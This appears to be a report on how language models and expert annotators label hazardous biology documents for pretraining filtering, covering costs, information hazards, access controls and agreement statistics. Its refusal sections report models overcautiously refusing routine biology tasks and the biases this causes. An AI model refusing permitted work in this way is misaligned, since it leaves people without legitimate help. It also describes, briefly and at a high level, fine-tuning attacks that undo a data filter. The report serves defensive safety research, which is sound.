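# Language models and biosecurity experts as labelers of hazardous biology documents

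## What is being labeled, and why models do the labeling

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text over billions of words. Most of that text comes from web crawls, which are automated copies of public web pages. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), a technical report on searching such collections for problematic content, reports that more than 80% of the tokens (word fragments) used to train GPT-3 came from Common Crawl. These collections are too big for anyone to read. Even the fairly small models that O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained from scratch for *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a pretraining corpus of 409,935,485 documents.

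A small part of such a corpus is biology that could help somebody make a weapon. How small depends on the definition of "hazardous", and biologists have not agreed on one. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which presents 542 questions for testing what models refuse to answer, argues that only a tiny fraction of biomedical knowledge could contribute to a catastrophe, and that the lack of a clear definition is a main obstacle to good safeguards. It sorts biology into three tiers and proposes keeping only the narrowest out of training data. Dual-use research of concern, which has legitimate uses as well as potential for misuse, would go to models with controlled access, and everything else would stay open to all.

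Developers have a practical reason to act on the text instead of the finished model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post says that even a model whose refusals have been removed is unlikely to help with a subject it knows nothing about. Filtering may also become more effective as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which tested the removal of medical knowledge, reports that filtering works better on larger models, with a 7,000-fold compute slowdown on medicine at 1.8 billion parameters.

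All of this presupposes that somebody has decided, document by document, what counts as hazardous. That decision is the label.

### Two uses for a label

One use of labeling is to measure the prevalence of hazardous biology, meaning the share of documents in a corpus that are hazardous. A developer draws a random sample, labels it and counts the hazardous documents. Researchers have done this for other kinds of unwanted text. Luccioni and Viviano (2021) examined about 1% of Common Crawl's files, the most their hardware could handle. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* cites their work and reports that they found hate speech on 2–6% of pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%.

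The other use of the labels is to train a filter classifier, a model small enough to run over the whole corpus, to remove hazardous documents. The classifier needs many hazardous examples and many harmless ones that resemble them, and a random sample contains too few of both. If one document in a thousand is hazardous, a random sample of 75,000 contains about 75 hazardous documents.

So the two jobs call for different samples, and a number from one can be badly misleading in the other. O'Brien and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to find proxy documents among web documents that a keyword list had already picked out. Proxy documents are texts on dual-use biology that researchers use in published work as a stand-in for truly dangerous text. The model labeled 8,538 of 74,865 documents as proxies, or 11.4%. But the keywords pick out only 8.42% of the corpus.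 If they missed nothing and the model made no mistakes, the share in the whole corpus would be just under 1%. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, but 11.4% would be too high an estimate of the prevalence by a factor of about twelve.

### From rubric to corpus

Specialists first write a rubric, the criteria for deciding whether a document is hazardous. Expert annotators, people with biosecurity or relevant laboratory training, apply it to a modest number of documents. After they settle their disagreements, their labels become the reference labels, which everyone treats as correct. The developer then gives the rubric to a language model and revises the prompt until the model's labels match the reference labels well enough. The language model, now called the model judge, labels tens of thousands of documents on its own. To estimate prevalence, the developer then needs only a statistical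 analysis of these labels. To build a filter, the developer trains a classifier on them, uses it to score every document in the corpus, and deletes those that score above a chosen threshold.

Each link inherits the mistakes of the links before it, though not all mistakes travel equally well.

| Link | A typical error | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric | The criteria omit a kind of hazard, or sweep in ordinary biology | In every later label; comparing labelers with one another cannot expose it |
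| Expert label | Slips from fatigue, or a habit that all the annotators share | Slips make a good model judge look worse than it is; a shared habit gets tuned into the prompt |
| Model label | The model overlooks one style of document, or overreacts to alarming vocabulary | The classifier learns the pattern; a prevalence estimate shifts, and a larger sample does not correct it |
| Filter classifier | The threshold is badly placed, or the corpus holds documents unlike the training set | Hazardous text stays in the corpus, or harmless biology leaves it |

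A classifier trained on many thousands of labels partly averages out scattered errors, so they do limited damage. Consistent errors are more dangerous because the classifier learns them as if they were part of the rubric.

Chen and colleagues had no labeled documents for comparing candidate filters for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some. The model wrote harmless documents by answering science questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. A version without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dual-use knowledge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with written criteria, was also the best labeler of these synthetic documents. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a much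 smaller model fine-tuned on labeled examples.

The ranking did not hold up on the real corpus. A two-step filter that added the prompted judge to the small classifier slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful questions instead of lowering it. Chen and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones, but they did not isolate the cause. The pattern is what one would expect from a flaw early in the process, in the test documents, that showed only after somebody had trained a whole model. They also read samples of the text that the classifier had flagged and found the flags correct, but that kind of check can catch only false alarms, not hazardous text that the filter let through.

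### Four numbers from one table

Suppose a corpus of 1,000 invented documents, 20 of which are truly hazardous under some rubric. A labeler goes through them all.

| | Truly hazardous | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all documents that are hazardous, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of hazardous documents that the labeler flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless documents that the labeler does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

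The last figure surprises people. A labeler that is right about 95% of harmless documents still produces three false alarms for every real find, simply because harmless documents are so much more common. Precision depends on the corpus as well as on the labeler:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

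A labeler with 94% precision on a test set that is half hazardous and half harmless would have only about 3% precision on a corpus where 0.2% of documents are hazardous. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore of little use for estimating how much harmless biology a filter will delete from a real corpus, unless the prevalence of hazards in that corpus is also known.

The table also shows that counting flags can give the wrong prevalence. The labeler flagged 6.5% of the documents when only 2% were hazardous. Correcting that figure requires the labeler's sensitivity and specificity, which researchers can measure only by comparing its labels with more trusted ones.

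### The price of 75,000 labels

At five minutes per document, experts would need 6,250 hours to label all 75,000 documents. A full virology paper would probably take them longer than five minutes.

Recruiters advertise hourly rates for this kind of expert work. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* posting is close to the labeling work considered here, with biologists who have sound judgment on biosecurity classifying prompts and conversations by structured guidelines. micro1's *Biosecurity & Synthetic Biology Expert* posting requires at least five years' experience, and the work includes a taxonomy of misuse scenarios and severity ratings. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic risk, has a *Plant Biology / Pathology Methods Consultants (part-time)* posting for a narrower specialty, and its rate serves here as an upper bound.

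| Posting | Hourly pay | Pay for 6,250 hours |
|---|---|---|
| micro1 | $50–$90 | $312,500–$562,500 |
| Mercor | $65–$70 | $406,250–$437,500 |
| SecureBio | $80–$150 | $500,000–$937,500 |

These sums cover one opinion per document and exclude any recruiter's fee. A developer who wants to see where experts disagree has to pay for at least two opinions per document. Fifteen experts, the number who wrote the questions for *BioTIER*, would need about 21 weeks at 20 hours a week. The developer must also trust each expert with text that may be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread creates risk.

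The compute used for the model's labeling is harder to determine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues list 4.45 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) under "Llama 3.3 70B Distillation" but don't define the entry. It very likely refers to the labeling, since synthetic data generation is listed separately and the amount of compute is plausible. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a model with 70 billion parameters uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At that rate, the entry covers about 318 million tokens, or some 4,200 for each of 75,000 documents, a plausible length for a web document plus instructions. One full training run in the paper took 3.14 × 10²² operations, so the labeling used about 0.14% as much compute as a run. Even if some of the labeling was counted under the other Llama entry, the two entries together come to less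 than 0.6% of a run.

At the training speed O'Brien and colleagues measured, 0.14% of a run takes about 22 hours on one H100, a data-center chip made by Nvidia. Labeling may well use the chip less efficiently than training does, but even at a tenth of the efficiency and $3 per chip-hour, the 75,000 labels would cost less than $700, or under a cent each. Five minutes of an expert's time at Mercor's lowest rate costs $5.42. A single pass of expert labels would therefore have cost roughly $400,000, nearly as much as the $476,000 compute contract for all the pretraining runs in *Deep Ignorance*.

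This comparison understates the cost of using the model because it counts only the cost of each additional label once the labeling system exists. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their prompt against documents that WMDP's creators had already sorted, and cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the WMDP datasets and tests. Expert work is still a fixed cost, but the model spreads it over more documents.

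The large model also requires too much compute to label the whole pretraining corpus. Reading all 500 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 7 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as the training run itself. Chen and colleagues likewise judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet too expensive to scan their whole corpus. The last labeler in the chain is therefore a filter classifier, which learns from the model judge much as the model judge was tuned to the experts.

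### Three questions about a label

A claim that a model labels "as well as an expert" can combine three separate questions: whether the model agrees with experts, whether experts agree with each other, and whether anyone's labels match the real danger. Each question needs its own evidence, because a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

Agreement between model and expert is the easiest thing to measure. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* reports preliminary signs that an automated grader matched human experts in scoring models' answers against a rubric. It presents automated grading as a way to rely less on slow and costly human studies, but calls for a more rigorous test of the grader. The graded answers were responses to requests for laboratory instructions, while a web corpus contains lecture notes, news stories and partly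 garbled copies of journal articles. Skill at grading such answers may not transfer to sorting these documents.

How to interpret a model's agreement with an expert depends on how often experts agree with each other. Suppose two virologists give the same label to 85 of 100 documents. A model that matches one of them on 85 is doing about as well as a second virologist, and a model that matches her on 95 may have picked up her personal habits. When hazards are rare, raw percentages also look too good, because two people who flag almost nothing will agree almost always. Chance-corrected measures adjust for this. Consensus procedures can hide disagreement among experts. Marshall and colleagues put every question through three rounds of expert review and kept only those that won consensus approval. This is a sensible way to build a clean test, but a filter also has to label the documents on which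 reviewers would have disagreed.

The hardest question is whether the labels track danger, and even perfect agreement between labelers would not settle it. If a rubric counted any page naming an influenza strain as hazardous, two experts and a model applying it correctly would all flag a clinic's vaccination leaflet. Published research has a subtler version of this problem. The documents that *Deep Ignorance* treats as ground truth come from WMDP, whose "forget" set includes papers that its makers used to write exam questions. A positive label therefore records, at least in part, where a paper came from. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the material is a fairly harmless proxy, and they leave aside the problem of drawing a precise boundary. They then measure the filter's success with WMDP questions, so the labels and the exam share an origin. A drop in the exam score shows that the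 filter removed what WMDP's makers had in mind, but it is weaker evidence that the filter would remove what a weapons program needs.

Evidence on that point has to come from outside the labels. The closest evidence comes from trials that test whether people do better at laboratory work with a model's help. Marshall and colleagues describe such trials as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. They cite one, run with models from mid-2025, that found no statistically significant overall benefit for novices, although many participants in both groups failed to complete the full workflow. Even a decisive trial would only compare people with and without an AI assistant, so it would not establish whether a particular document should have been in the training text.

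## Handling rules for hazardous text, rubrics and label sets

Before labeling begins, a team working with hazardous biology documents has to decide who may read the text and on which computers, whether it may be sent to a company's hosted model, how long to keep the labels, and how much of the work to publish. How strict these rules should be depends on how much harm the material could do, which is hard to judge because nearly all of the text was already on the public web.

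### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defined an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable reader could work out alone. An attention hazard arises when someone merely points to a potent idea or piece of data, even one that is already published.

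Attention hazards matter most for labeling. Bostrom argues that someone who wants to do harm must search countless possible routes for the ones that work, so a defender's careful account of the worst dangers can save an attacker much of the search. Clumsy secrecy can have the same effect, since trying to suppress an idea suggests that it is valuable.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases in which concern about biological weapons drew others' interest to them. When Western powers renounced the weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan concluded that those powers thought them useful, and American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own program. The paper also argues that biology has no clear line between information that only a malicious person could want and information that everyone may have, so it offers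 rules of thumb. Information is highly hazardous only if it adds a lot to what is already widely available. Where a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to release. The hazard also depends on who the likely misusers are, since a few sophisticated adversaries will find the easy facts anyway, but many unsophisticated ones may be stuck without a fact that a specialist could find quickly.

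### What a label adds to public text

It is fair to ask why a labeling team should take special care with documents from a web crawl. Anyone could have downloaded them, so restricting access to a copy inconveniences researchers without protecting anyone.

The usual argument for treating labels on public documents as hazardous is that they identify which documents are dangerous, even though they make no single document more dangerous than it was on the web. In the previous section's corpus of 1,000 invented documents, 20 were hazardous. Someone reading at random would get through about 50 documents for each hazardous one, which takes a little over four hours at five minutes per document. The labeler flagged 65 documents, 16 of them hazardous, so someone reading only those would find a hazardous one in about every four documents, or every 20 minutes. Even that mediocre labeler shortened the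 search by a factor of twelve. A set of adjudicated expert labels would eliminate the search.

Someone could also train a model on a collection of hazardous documents, which would be harder to do with scattered ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a chosen subject) on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. They consider this limited protection, since an attacker equipped to run 100 steps could easily run thousands. They expect good training data to be scarcer. Their own attacks used the 24,453 documents of the WMDP "forget" set, and they suggest that a truly hazardous set could be substantially harder to build. A leaked label set would give an attacker that data and could help them undo the filter it was used to make. The filtered models could also use hazardous information placed in the prompt,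 so a well-sorted library would be useful even to an attacker who trained nothing. O'Brien and colleagues note that how much a model gains from a more carefully built dataset is still poorly understood.

The rubric can itself reveal hazardous information. Suppose a bakery wants to keep its sourdough method off the web. The instruction "flag pages about bread" reveals nothing about the method, but "flag any page that states the temperature of the second rise, because imitators always get that wrong" reveals the most valuable thing the bakery knows, even to someone who never sees a flagged page. Annotators need criteria this specific to separate a working method from a textbook account. In the terms Lewis and colleagues use, such criteria can point straight to the hardest piece of the puzzle.

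I would not push the aggregation argument too far, though, and it has a limit that follows from the costs in the previous section.

If a model can label 75,000 documents for less than $700, a person with bad intentions can do the same with an open-weight model and a public crawl, so keeping bulk model labels secret protects less than it seems to. This is most true of broad categories, since a list of pages about ordinary virology adds little to what a library catalog offers. The specialists' rubric and the reference labels that the developer used to tune the prompt deserve the strictest protection, because such a person cannot get them for $700. They are also small enough to lock away.

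### Who may read, and under what controls

Training in biosecurity qualifies a person to judge a document, but it does not show that the person is trustworthy. Marshall and colleagues propose three tiers of access and would require further in-depth vetting for the narrowest, even of biosecurity specialists. A labeling team can similarly have ordinary biologists sort the many harmless and borderline documents and pass the worrying remainder to a smaller, vetted group, so that few people see the worrying documents collected together.

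*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller scheme of this kind, with five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The scheme sorts data by what an AI model could learn from it and applies stricter controls at each higher level.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
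| BDL-1 | The general makeup of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with audit logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users with hardware keys |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of the use, with work in a secured environment |
| BDL-4 | Traits of variants more dangerous than known natural strains, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Pre-screening as well as a secured environment |

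The secured environment is a trusted research environment, a setup already used in health research. Approved researchers run their code on isolated machines where the data is held, and take away only results that have passed a check. OpenSAFELY, which handles health records in England, works this way.

The proposal aims to control newly created pathogen data, mostly sequences and laboratory measurements, before they become generally available, whereas web text is already available. The supporting evidence also comes from models of biological sequences. Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, did poorly on viruses that infect humans when its makers left the relevant viral genomes out of its training data, and it improved after other researchers fine-tuned it on some of them. Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels preliminary. The levels are based on the assumption that a model needs data closely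 related to an ability to gain it, and would need revision if models could generalize from sequences alone.

So a labeling team cannot use the levels to decide which web pages are hazardous, but it can adopt the controls. A label set is new data even when every text in it is old, and its makers can still decide who gets it. Some of the cheaper controls suit a small team well, such as logging who opened what and sending an alert about unusually large downloads in the week before someone leaves the job.

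### Hosted or local

When a developer uses a hosted model, it sends each document and the rubric over the internet to the provider's computers, which return a label. After 75,000 requests, the provider has handled every document and label, as well as the rubric. The developer then depends on the provider's security and deletion rules as well as its own.

Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, so a team can run it on its own machines, even ones with no internet connection. Llama 3.3 70B, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a labeler, is open-weight and could run inside a trusted research environment. The team would need to supply the chips and staff time, and might have to accept a weaker model. This is easier for companies that build their own models. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, for example, could label with Claude without sending anything to an outside provider.

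A hosted model under a suitable contract may be an acceptable risk for broad dual-use material. Security alone is a strong reason to use a local model for the narrowest tier, and hosted models' safeguards may also interfere with the labeling.

### Refusals as missing labels

Providers restrict the use of their models for biology because they think the models could help someone misuse it. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 protections equivalent to its ASL-3 safety level, which is meant for models that could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having high capability in biology and chemistry. Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro below its critical level but still added precautions. Marshall and colleagues also find little guidance on access for verified researchers, since most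 policies assume a model is either public or private. A labeling team therefore needs to arrange any exemption with its provider before labeling starts.

Without an exemption, safeguards can block a request even if it only asks for a judgment. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of model and software on 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks with a concealed hazard. In one version of the test, the model only had to decide whether someone should accept or refuse the task, which is close to labeling. In one configuration of GPT-5.5, the provider's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks before the model could answer, and the model itself decided that another 20% called for refusal. In a label set, a block would leave the document unlabeled, whereas a mistaken verdict would give it the wrong label.

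Filters will probably leave gaps in the labels for web text by blocking many openly worded hazardous documents, together with harmless papers on the same pathogens. When Wintermute and colleagues asked the models to carry out the tasks, most configurations refused routine work more often than the concealed hazards. Refusal rates on the two sets had a correlation of 0.91 across configurations, probably because the filters reacted to alarming words. The experts who wrote the hazardous tasks had deliberately avoided such words and hidden the danger in attached files, which a scientist writing an article has no reason to do.

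In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 protein-design prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The rate depended strongly on the provider, which they attribute more to the route of access than to the model's weights. One new version of Claude was also much worse than its predecessors at distinguishing risky prompts from harmless ones in its refusals. A team that changes versions halfway through a project may therefore change which documents the model refuses to label. These prompts asked for help with design, so refusal rates for labeling could be quite different.

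An example shows the bias. Suppose a random sample of 10,000 documents contains 200 hazardous ones, a prevalence of 2%. A hosted model refuses to label 120 of the hazardous documents and 200 harmless ones with alarming vocabulary. It labels the other 9,680 correctly, so it finds 80 of the 200 hazardous documents.

| Treatment of the 320 refusals | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| Drop them from the sample | 80 of 9,680, or 0.83% |
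| Count them all as harmless | 80 of 10,000, or 0.80% |
| Count them all as hazardous | 400 of 10,000, or 4.00% |
| Label them by other means | 200 of 10,000, or 2.00% |

Had the model refused 320 documents at random, dropping them would have cost a little precision in the estimate and caused no bias. Here it hides more than half of the hazard, although the model never gave a wrong label. If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, $r_h$ the share of hazardous documents that the model refuses and $r_b$ the share of harmless ones, then the prevalence among the documents it answers is

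$$\frac{\pi(1-r_h)}{\pi(1-r_h)+(1-\pi)(1-r_b)}$$

The estimated share of hazardous documents is too low when the model refuses hazardous documents more often than harmless ones, and too high when it refuses harmless ones more often. The second case could arise in a pool selected by a keyword list, where even the harmless documents are full of pathogen names. If the true share were 2% and the model refused 10% of the hazardous documents and 40% of the harmless ones, the estimate would be about 3%.

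The second and third rows of the table give bounds. If the given labels are correct, the true figure for the sample lies between 0.8% and 4%, whatever the pattern of refusals. To narrow the range, the team can run a local model on the refused documents or give them to experts. An expert would need about 27 hours to label all 320, but under seven to label a random 80. If 30 of those 80 proved hazardous, the team would estimate 120 hazardous documents among the 320, which would again put the figure for the sample at 2%.

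These rules work only if the team notices when a model refuses. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in language models, reports a test of refusal detectors on 200 replies, 94 of which human annotators had judged to be refusals. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" missed 41 of the refusals, mostly because the models had declined in indirect language. GPT-4o, prompted to detect refusals, missed about 10. In a labeling project, a badly written script could record a missed refusal as "harmless" by default, or as "hazardous" because that word appears in the reply.

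Researchers often drop refusals from their analyses. Wintermute and colleagues left refused runs out of their pass rates, though they counted all attempts when they reported refusal rates. In another field, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), an experiment on AI-edited posts, removed every text that a model had refused to edit. This can be reasonable, but the results then apply only to texts that the models would process, and the refused texts may matter most for a prevalence estimate.

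### How long to keep the labels

A team needs its labels after the project ends, to investigate a filter's errors or train a better filter, but storing them longer leaves more time for them to leak. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a secured environment store only the data required for the stated purpose, and that it store derived features instead of raw data where possible.

If hazardous documents come from a public web corpus, deleting their text but keeping a list of their identifiers and labels achieves little, because anyone with the list can fetch the documents again. Publishing a corpus both before and after filtering also exposes them, because a reader can compare the two versions to find what was removed. A trained filter classifier can leak the set indirectly, because anyone who has it can run it over a public crawl and collect the documents it flags.

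A sensible rule would be to delete the assembled hazardous documents and their identifiers by a set date, and to keep the counts and error rates indefinitely. The rubric and a small, well-guarded set of reference labels could be kept longer than the documents, because later checks depend on them.

### What to publish

Research groups differ in how much of their material they release. O'Brien and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, released their models and filtering code. But they printed "REDACTED" in place of the criteria in their labeling prompt and, "in an abundance of caution", withheld the data they had filtered out. The WMDP documents they used are available only on application. Wintermute and colleagues published two example tasks and restrict access to the full set of 107. SecureBio offers the *BioTIER* questions to AI developers for testing models before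 release and runs a public tracker of how models respond. Weidener and colleagues released all their prompts, which they built from public protein databases.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) presents evidence that language models can help people with little training in biology perform at or above expert level on some tasks. In its impact statement, the paper acknowledges that this finding is itself an attention hazard, but defends publication on the ground that hiding it would hold back safeguards. That reasoning applies less well to a rubric, because its details are more useful to an attacker and less useful to the public than a general finding is.

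RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has a written procedure for deciding what to disclose. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) asks research teams to assess a project when they propose it, again within eight weeks of its start or by its midpoint, and once more before publication. The teams score likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, and a grid converts the scores into one of four recommendations: publish normally, publish without the hazardous details, share only with selected people who need to know, or do not do the research. For a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, the grid recommends publishing without the hazardous details, so the team would leave out the method and any sensitive datasets, much as a labeling team does when it redacts its rubric.

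Atanda and colleagues warn that the grid handles rare catastrophes badly, because a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance can fall in the same box. Hazardous biology involves many such risks. The center's leaders can consult outside experts but make the final decision themselves. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that self-regulation from start to finish is appropriate for the risks of AI trained on pathogen data, and want a neutral body with deadlines and a right of appeal.

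All these restrictions hinder research. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralize, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. Lewis and colleagues point out that this limited how many groups could work on a treatment. The secrecy also delayed the discovery that the danger was smaller than it had seemed. When other laboratories eventually received the strains, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

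Leaving a rubric unpublished can cause the same kind of delay, because outsiders cannot run it with another model, check a sample of the labels or notice that one criterion also covers ordinary vaccine research. Comparing labelers cannot reveal flaws in the rubric, so someone outside the team has to read it.

Gated access can restore part of that check. A developer could let a few vetted outsiders rerun the labeling inside a secured environment, and publish the agreement figures, the number of refusals and a set of harmless documents that nearly counted as hazardous. But Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that the committees controlling access to human genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months over a request and sometimes make decisions that look arbitrary. After a wait that long, the developer may already have used the filter to train a model before a critic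 can check it.

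## Expert reference labels and how far experts agree

Once the handling rules are settled, a few experts read and label several hundred documents. Every later step relies on these reference labels, so the developer needs to know how the experts reached them and how often another qualified expert would have decided differently.

### Choosing experts and testing the rubric

Judging a biology document takes several kinds of knowledge, and few people have them all. A virologist with years in the laboratory can tell whether a method would work and which steps its author left out. A biosecurity specialist is more likely to know what information is already public and what held back past weapons programs. Both may know little about plant disease or toxins. Marshall and colleagues' 15 question writers all had doctorates and came from virology, microbiology, biosecurity and other dual-use fields.

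Some questions about a document don't need an expert. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts appraised 24 papers on whether a virus causes breast cancer. For each paper, three experts from a panel of seven clinicians and scientists answered the questions that called for specialist judgment, and a single trainee answered the others, such as when and where the paper appeared. A labeling team could save expert hours in the same way, by having a cheaper reader record each page's document type and whether the text is too garbled to use.

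The experts then try out the rubric on perhaps 50 documents. For example, two bakers label 50 pages for the bakery in the previous section, which wants to keep its sourdough method off the web. They disagree on nine pages, six of which are recipes with one step missing. The rubric covered pages that give the method, but not pages that leave out a step. The bakery adds a rule to flag such a page if a trained baker could fill the gap from an ordinary cookbook. The bakers then test the new rubric on fresh pages, because they have just discussed the nine and will agree on them even if the rubric is still unclear. The pilot pages are left out of the final set for the same reason.

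### Double labeling and adjudication

A medical study offers a good template for the main round. Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, needed reference answers to questions about patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each patient's records can run to dozens of documents. A senior haematologist trained four oncologists on the questions, the answer formats and when to abstain. Two of the four then reviewed each patient independently. The software stored their answers in separate logs and did not show them each other's answers or anything a model had written.

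Where the two oncologists differed, the haematologist saw both answers and the evidence each oncologist had selected, and could adopt either answer or give a third. The oncologists agreed on 326 of 500 questions, and the haematologist settled another 143. The study dropped the remaining 31, nearly all because both oncologists had abstained.

Moll and colleagues assigned patients at random so that no two oncologists worked together much more often than any others. *Custom Named Entity Recognition and Topic Classification for Global Health Publications* (2026) reports that the 14 biomedical experts who labeled the NCBI Disease Corpus, a collection of texts with the disease names marked, were also paired at random. Random pairing matters for hazardous documents because two virologists from the same laboratory may share a habit, and if they always label together, their agreement will look like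 accuracy. Hiding the model's output also matters, because an expert who sees the model's label first may drift toward it, which would inflate any later measure of how well the model matches the expert.

Adjudication still leaves mistakes. Moll and colleagues later reviewed 115 cases in which an AI system's answer differed from the reference answer. In 11 of them the reference answer was wrong, and in another 39 the records supported either answer. They checked only cases where the system disagreed, so they would have missed any error that the experts and the system shared. They also acknowledge that the haematologist who drafted the questions was the only adjudicator. In a biosecurity project, the person who wrote the rubric would be a natural choice of adjudicator but is also the least likely to notice an unclear criterion.

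The team should keep the labels from before adjudication. Adjudication replaces two opinions with one, so a team that overwrites the original labels can no longer calculate how often its experts agreed. It also can't identify the documents they disagreed on, which it needs to improve the rubric and to judge whether a second expert would have made the same apparent mistake as a model judge.

Two experts who each spend five minutes on each of 600 documents would work 100 hours in total, which would cost $6,500 to $7,000 at Mercor's rates. Adjudication and the pilot add to that, but the total stays far below the first section's figure of roughly $400,000 for a single pass over 75,000 documents.

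### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement, written $p_o$ for observed agreement, is the share of documents to which two experts give the same label. It does not correct for chance agreement, so two people who labeled by tossing coins would still agree on about half the documents.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each expert flags a document. If one expert flags a share $f_1$ of the documents and the other a share $f_2$, then

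$$p_e = f_1 f_2 + (1 - f_1)(1 - f_2)$$

Kappa is 1 when the experts agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance would predict, and negative when they agree less often.

Kappa compares two people who have both labeled every document. In a larger project, different experts label different documents, and the rubric may ask for a score from 0 to 3 instead of a yes or no. Krippendorff's alpha covers these cases:

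$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average difference between labels that experts gave to the same document. $D_e$ is the average difference between any two labels in the whole pool, whichever documents they belong to. Written out,

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u \frac{1}{m_u - 1}\sum_{i \neq j} d(x_{ui}, x_{uj}), \qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a \neq b} d(x_a, x_b)$$

where $x_{ui}$ is the label that expert $i$ gave to document $u$, $m_u$ is the number of labels for that document, and $n$ is the total number of labels on documents that have at least two. A document with only one label drops out because there is nothing to compare it with. For yes-or-no labels, $d$ is 0 when two labels match and 1 when they differ. For scores it can be the squared difference, so that a 2 against a 3 adds 1 to the disagreement while a 0 against a 3 adds 9.

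### When nearly every document is harmless

Suppose two experts label the same 1,000 documents. Each flags 20, and they have 10 flags in common.

| | Second expert flags | Second expert does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| First expert does not flag | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

They agree on 980 documents, or 98%. But two people who each flagged 2% of the documents at random would already agree on $0.02^2 + 0.98^2$, or 96.08%, so

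$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} = 0.49$$

Alpha is also 0.49. Each expert flagged only half of the documents that the other flagged. Nearly all of the 98% agreement comes from the 970 documents that neither expert flagged, and most of those were probably easy to judge, such as recipes or football results.

In a balanced sample, the same 98% agreement would be excellent. If each expert flags 500 of 1,000 documents and they disagree on 20, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.96. If a report gives only "98% agreement", readers can't tell which of the two pairs of experts it describes.

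A well-known drawback of kappa is that it can fall when hazards become rarer, even if the experts are just as good. Suppose two experts each catch 90% of hazardous documents and flag 2% of harmless ones, making their mistakes independently.

| | Half the documents are hazardous | 2% of the documents are hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 89% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| Share of one expert's flags that the other also flags | 88% | 44% |

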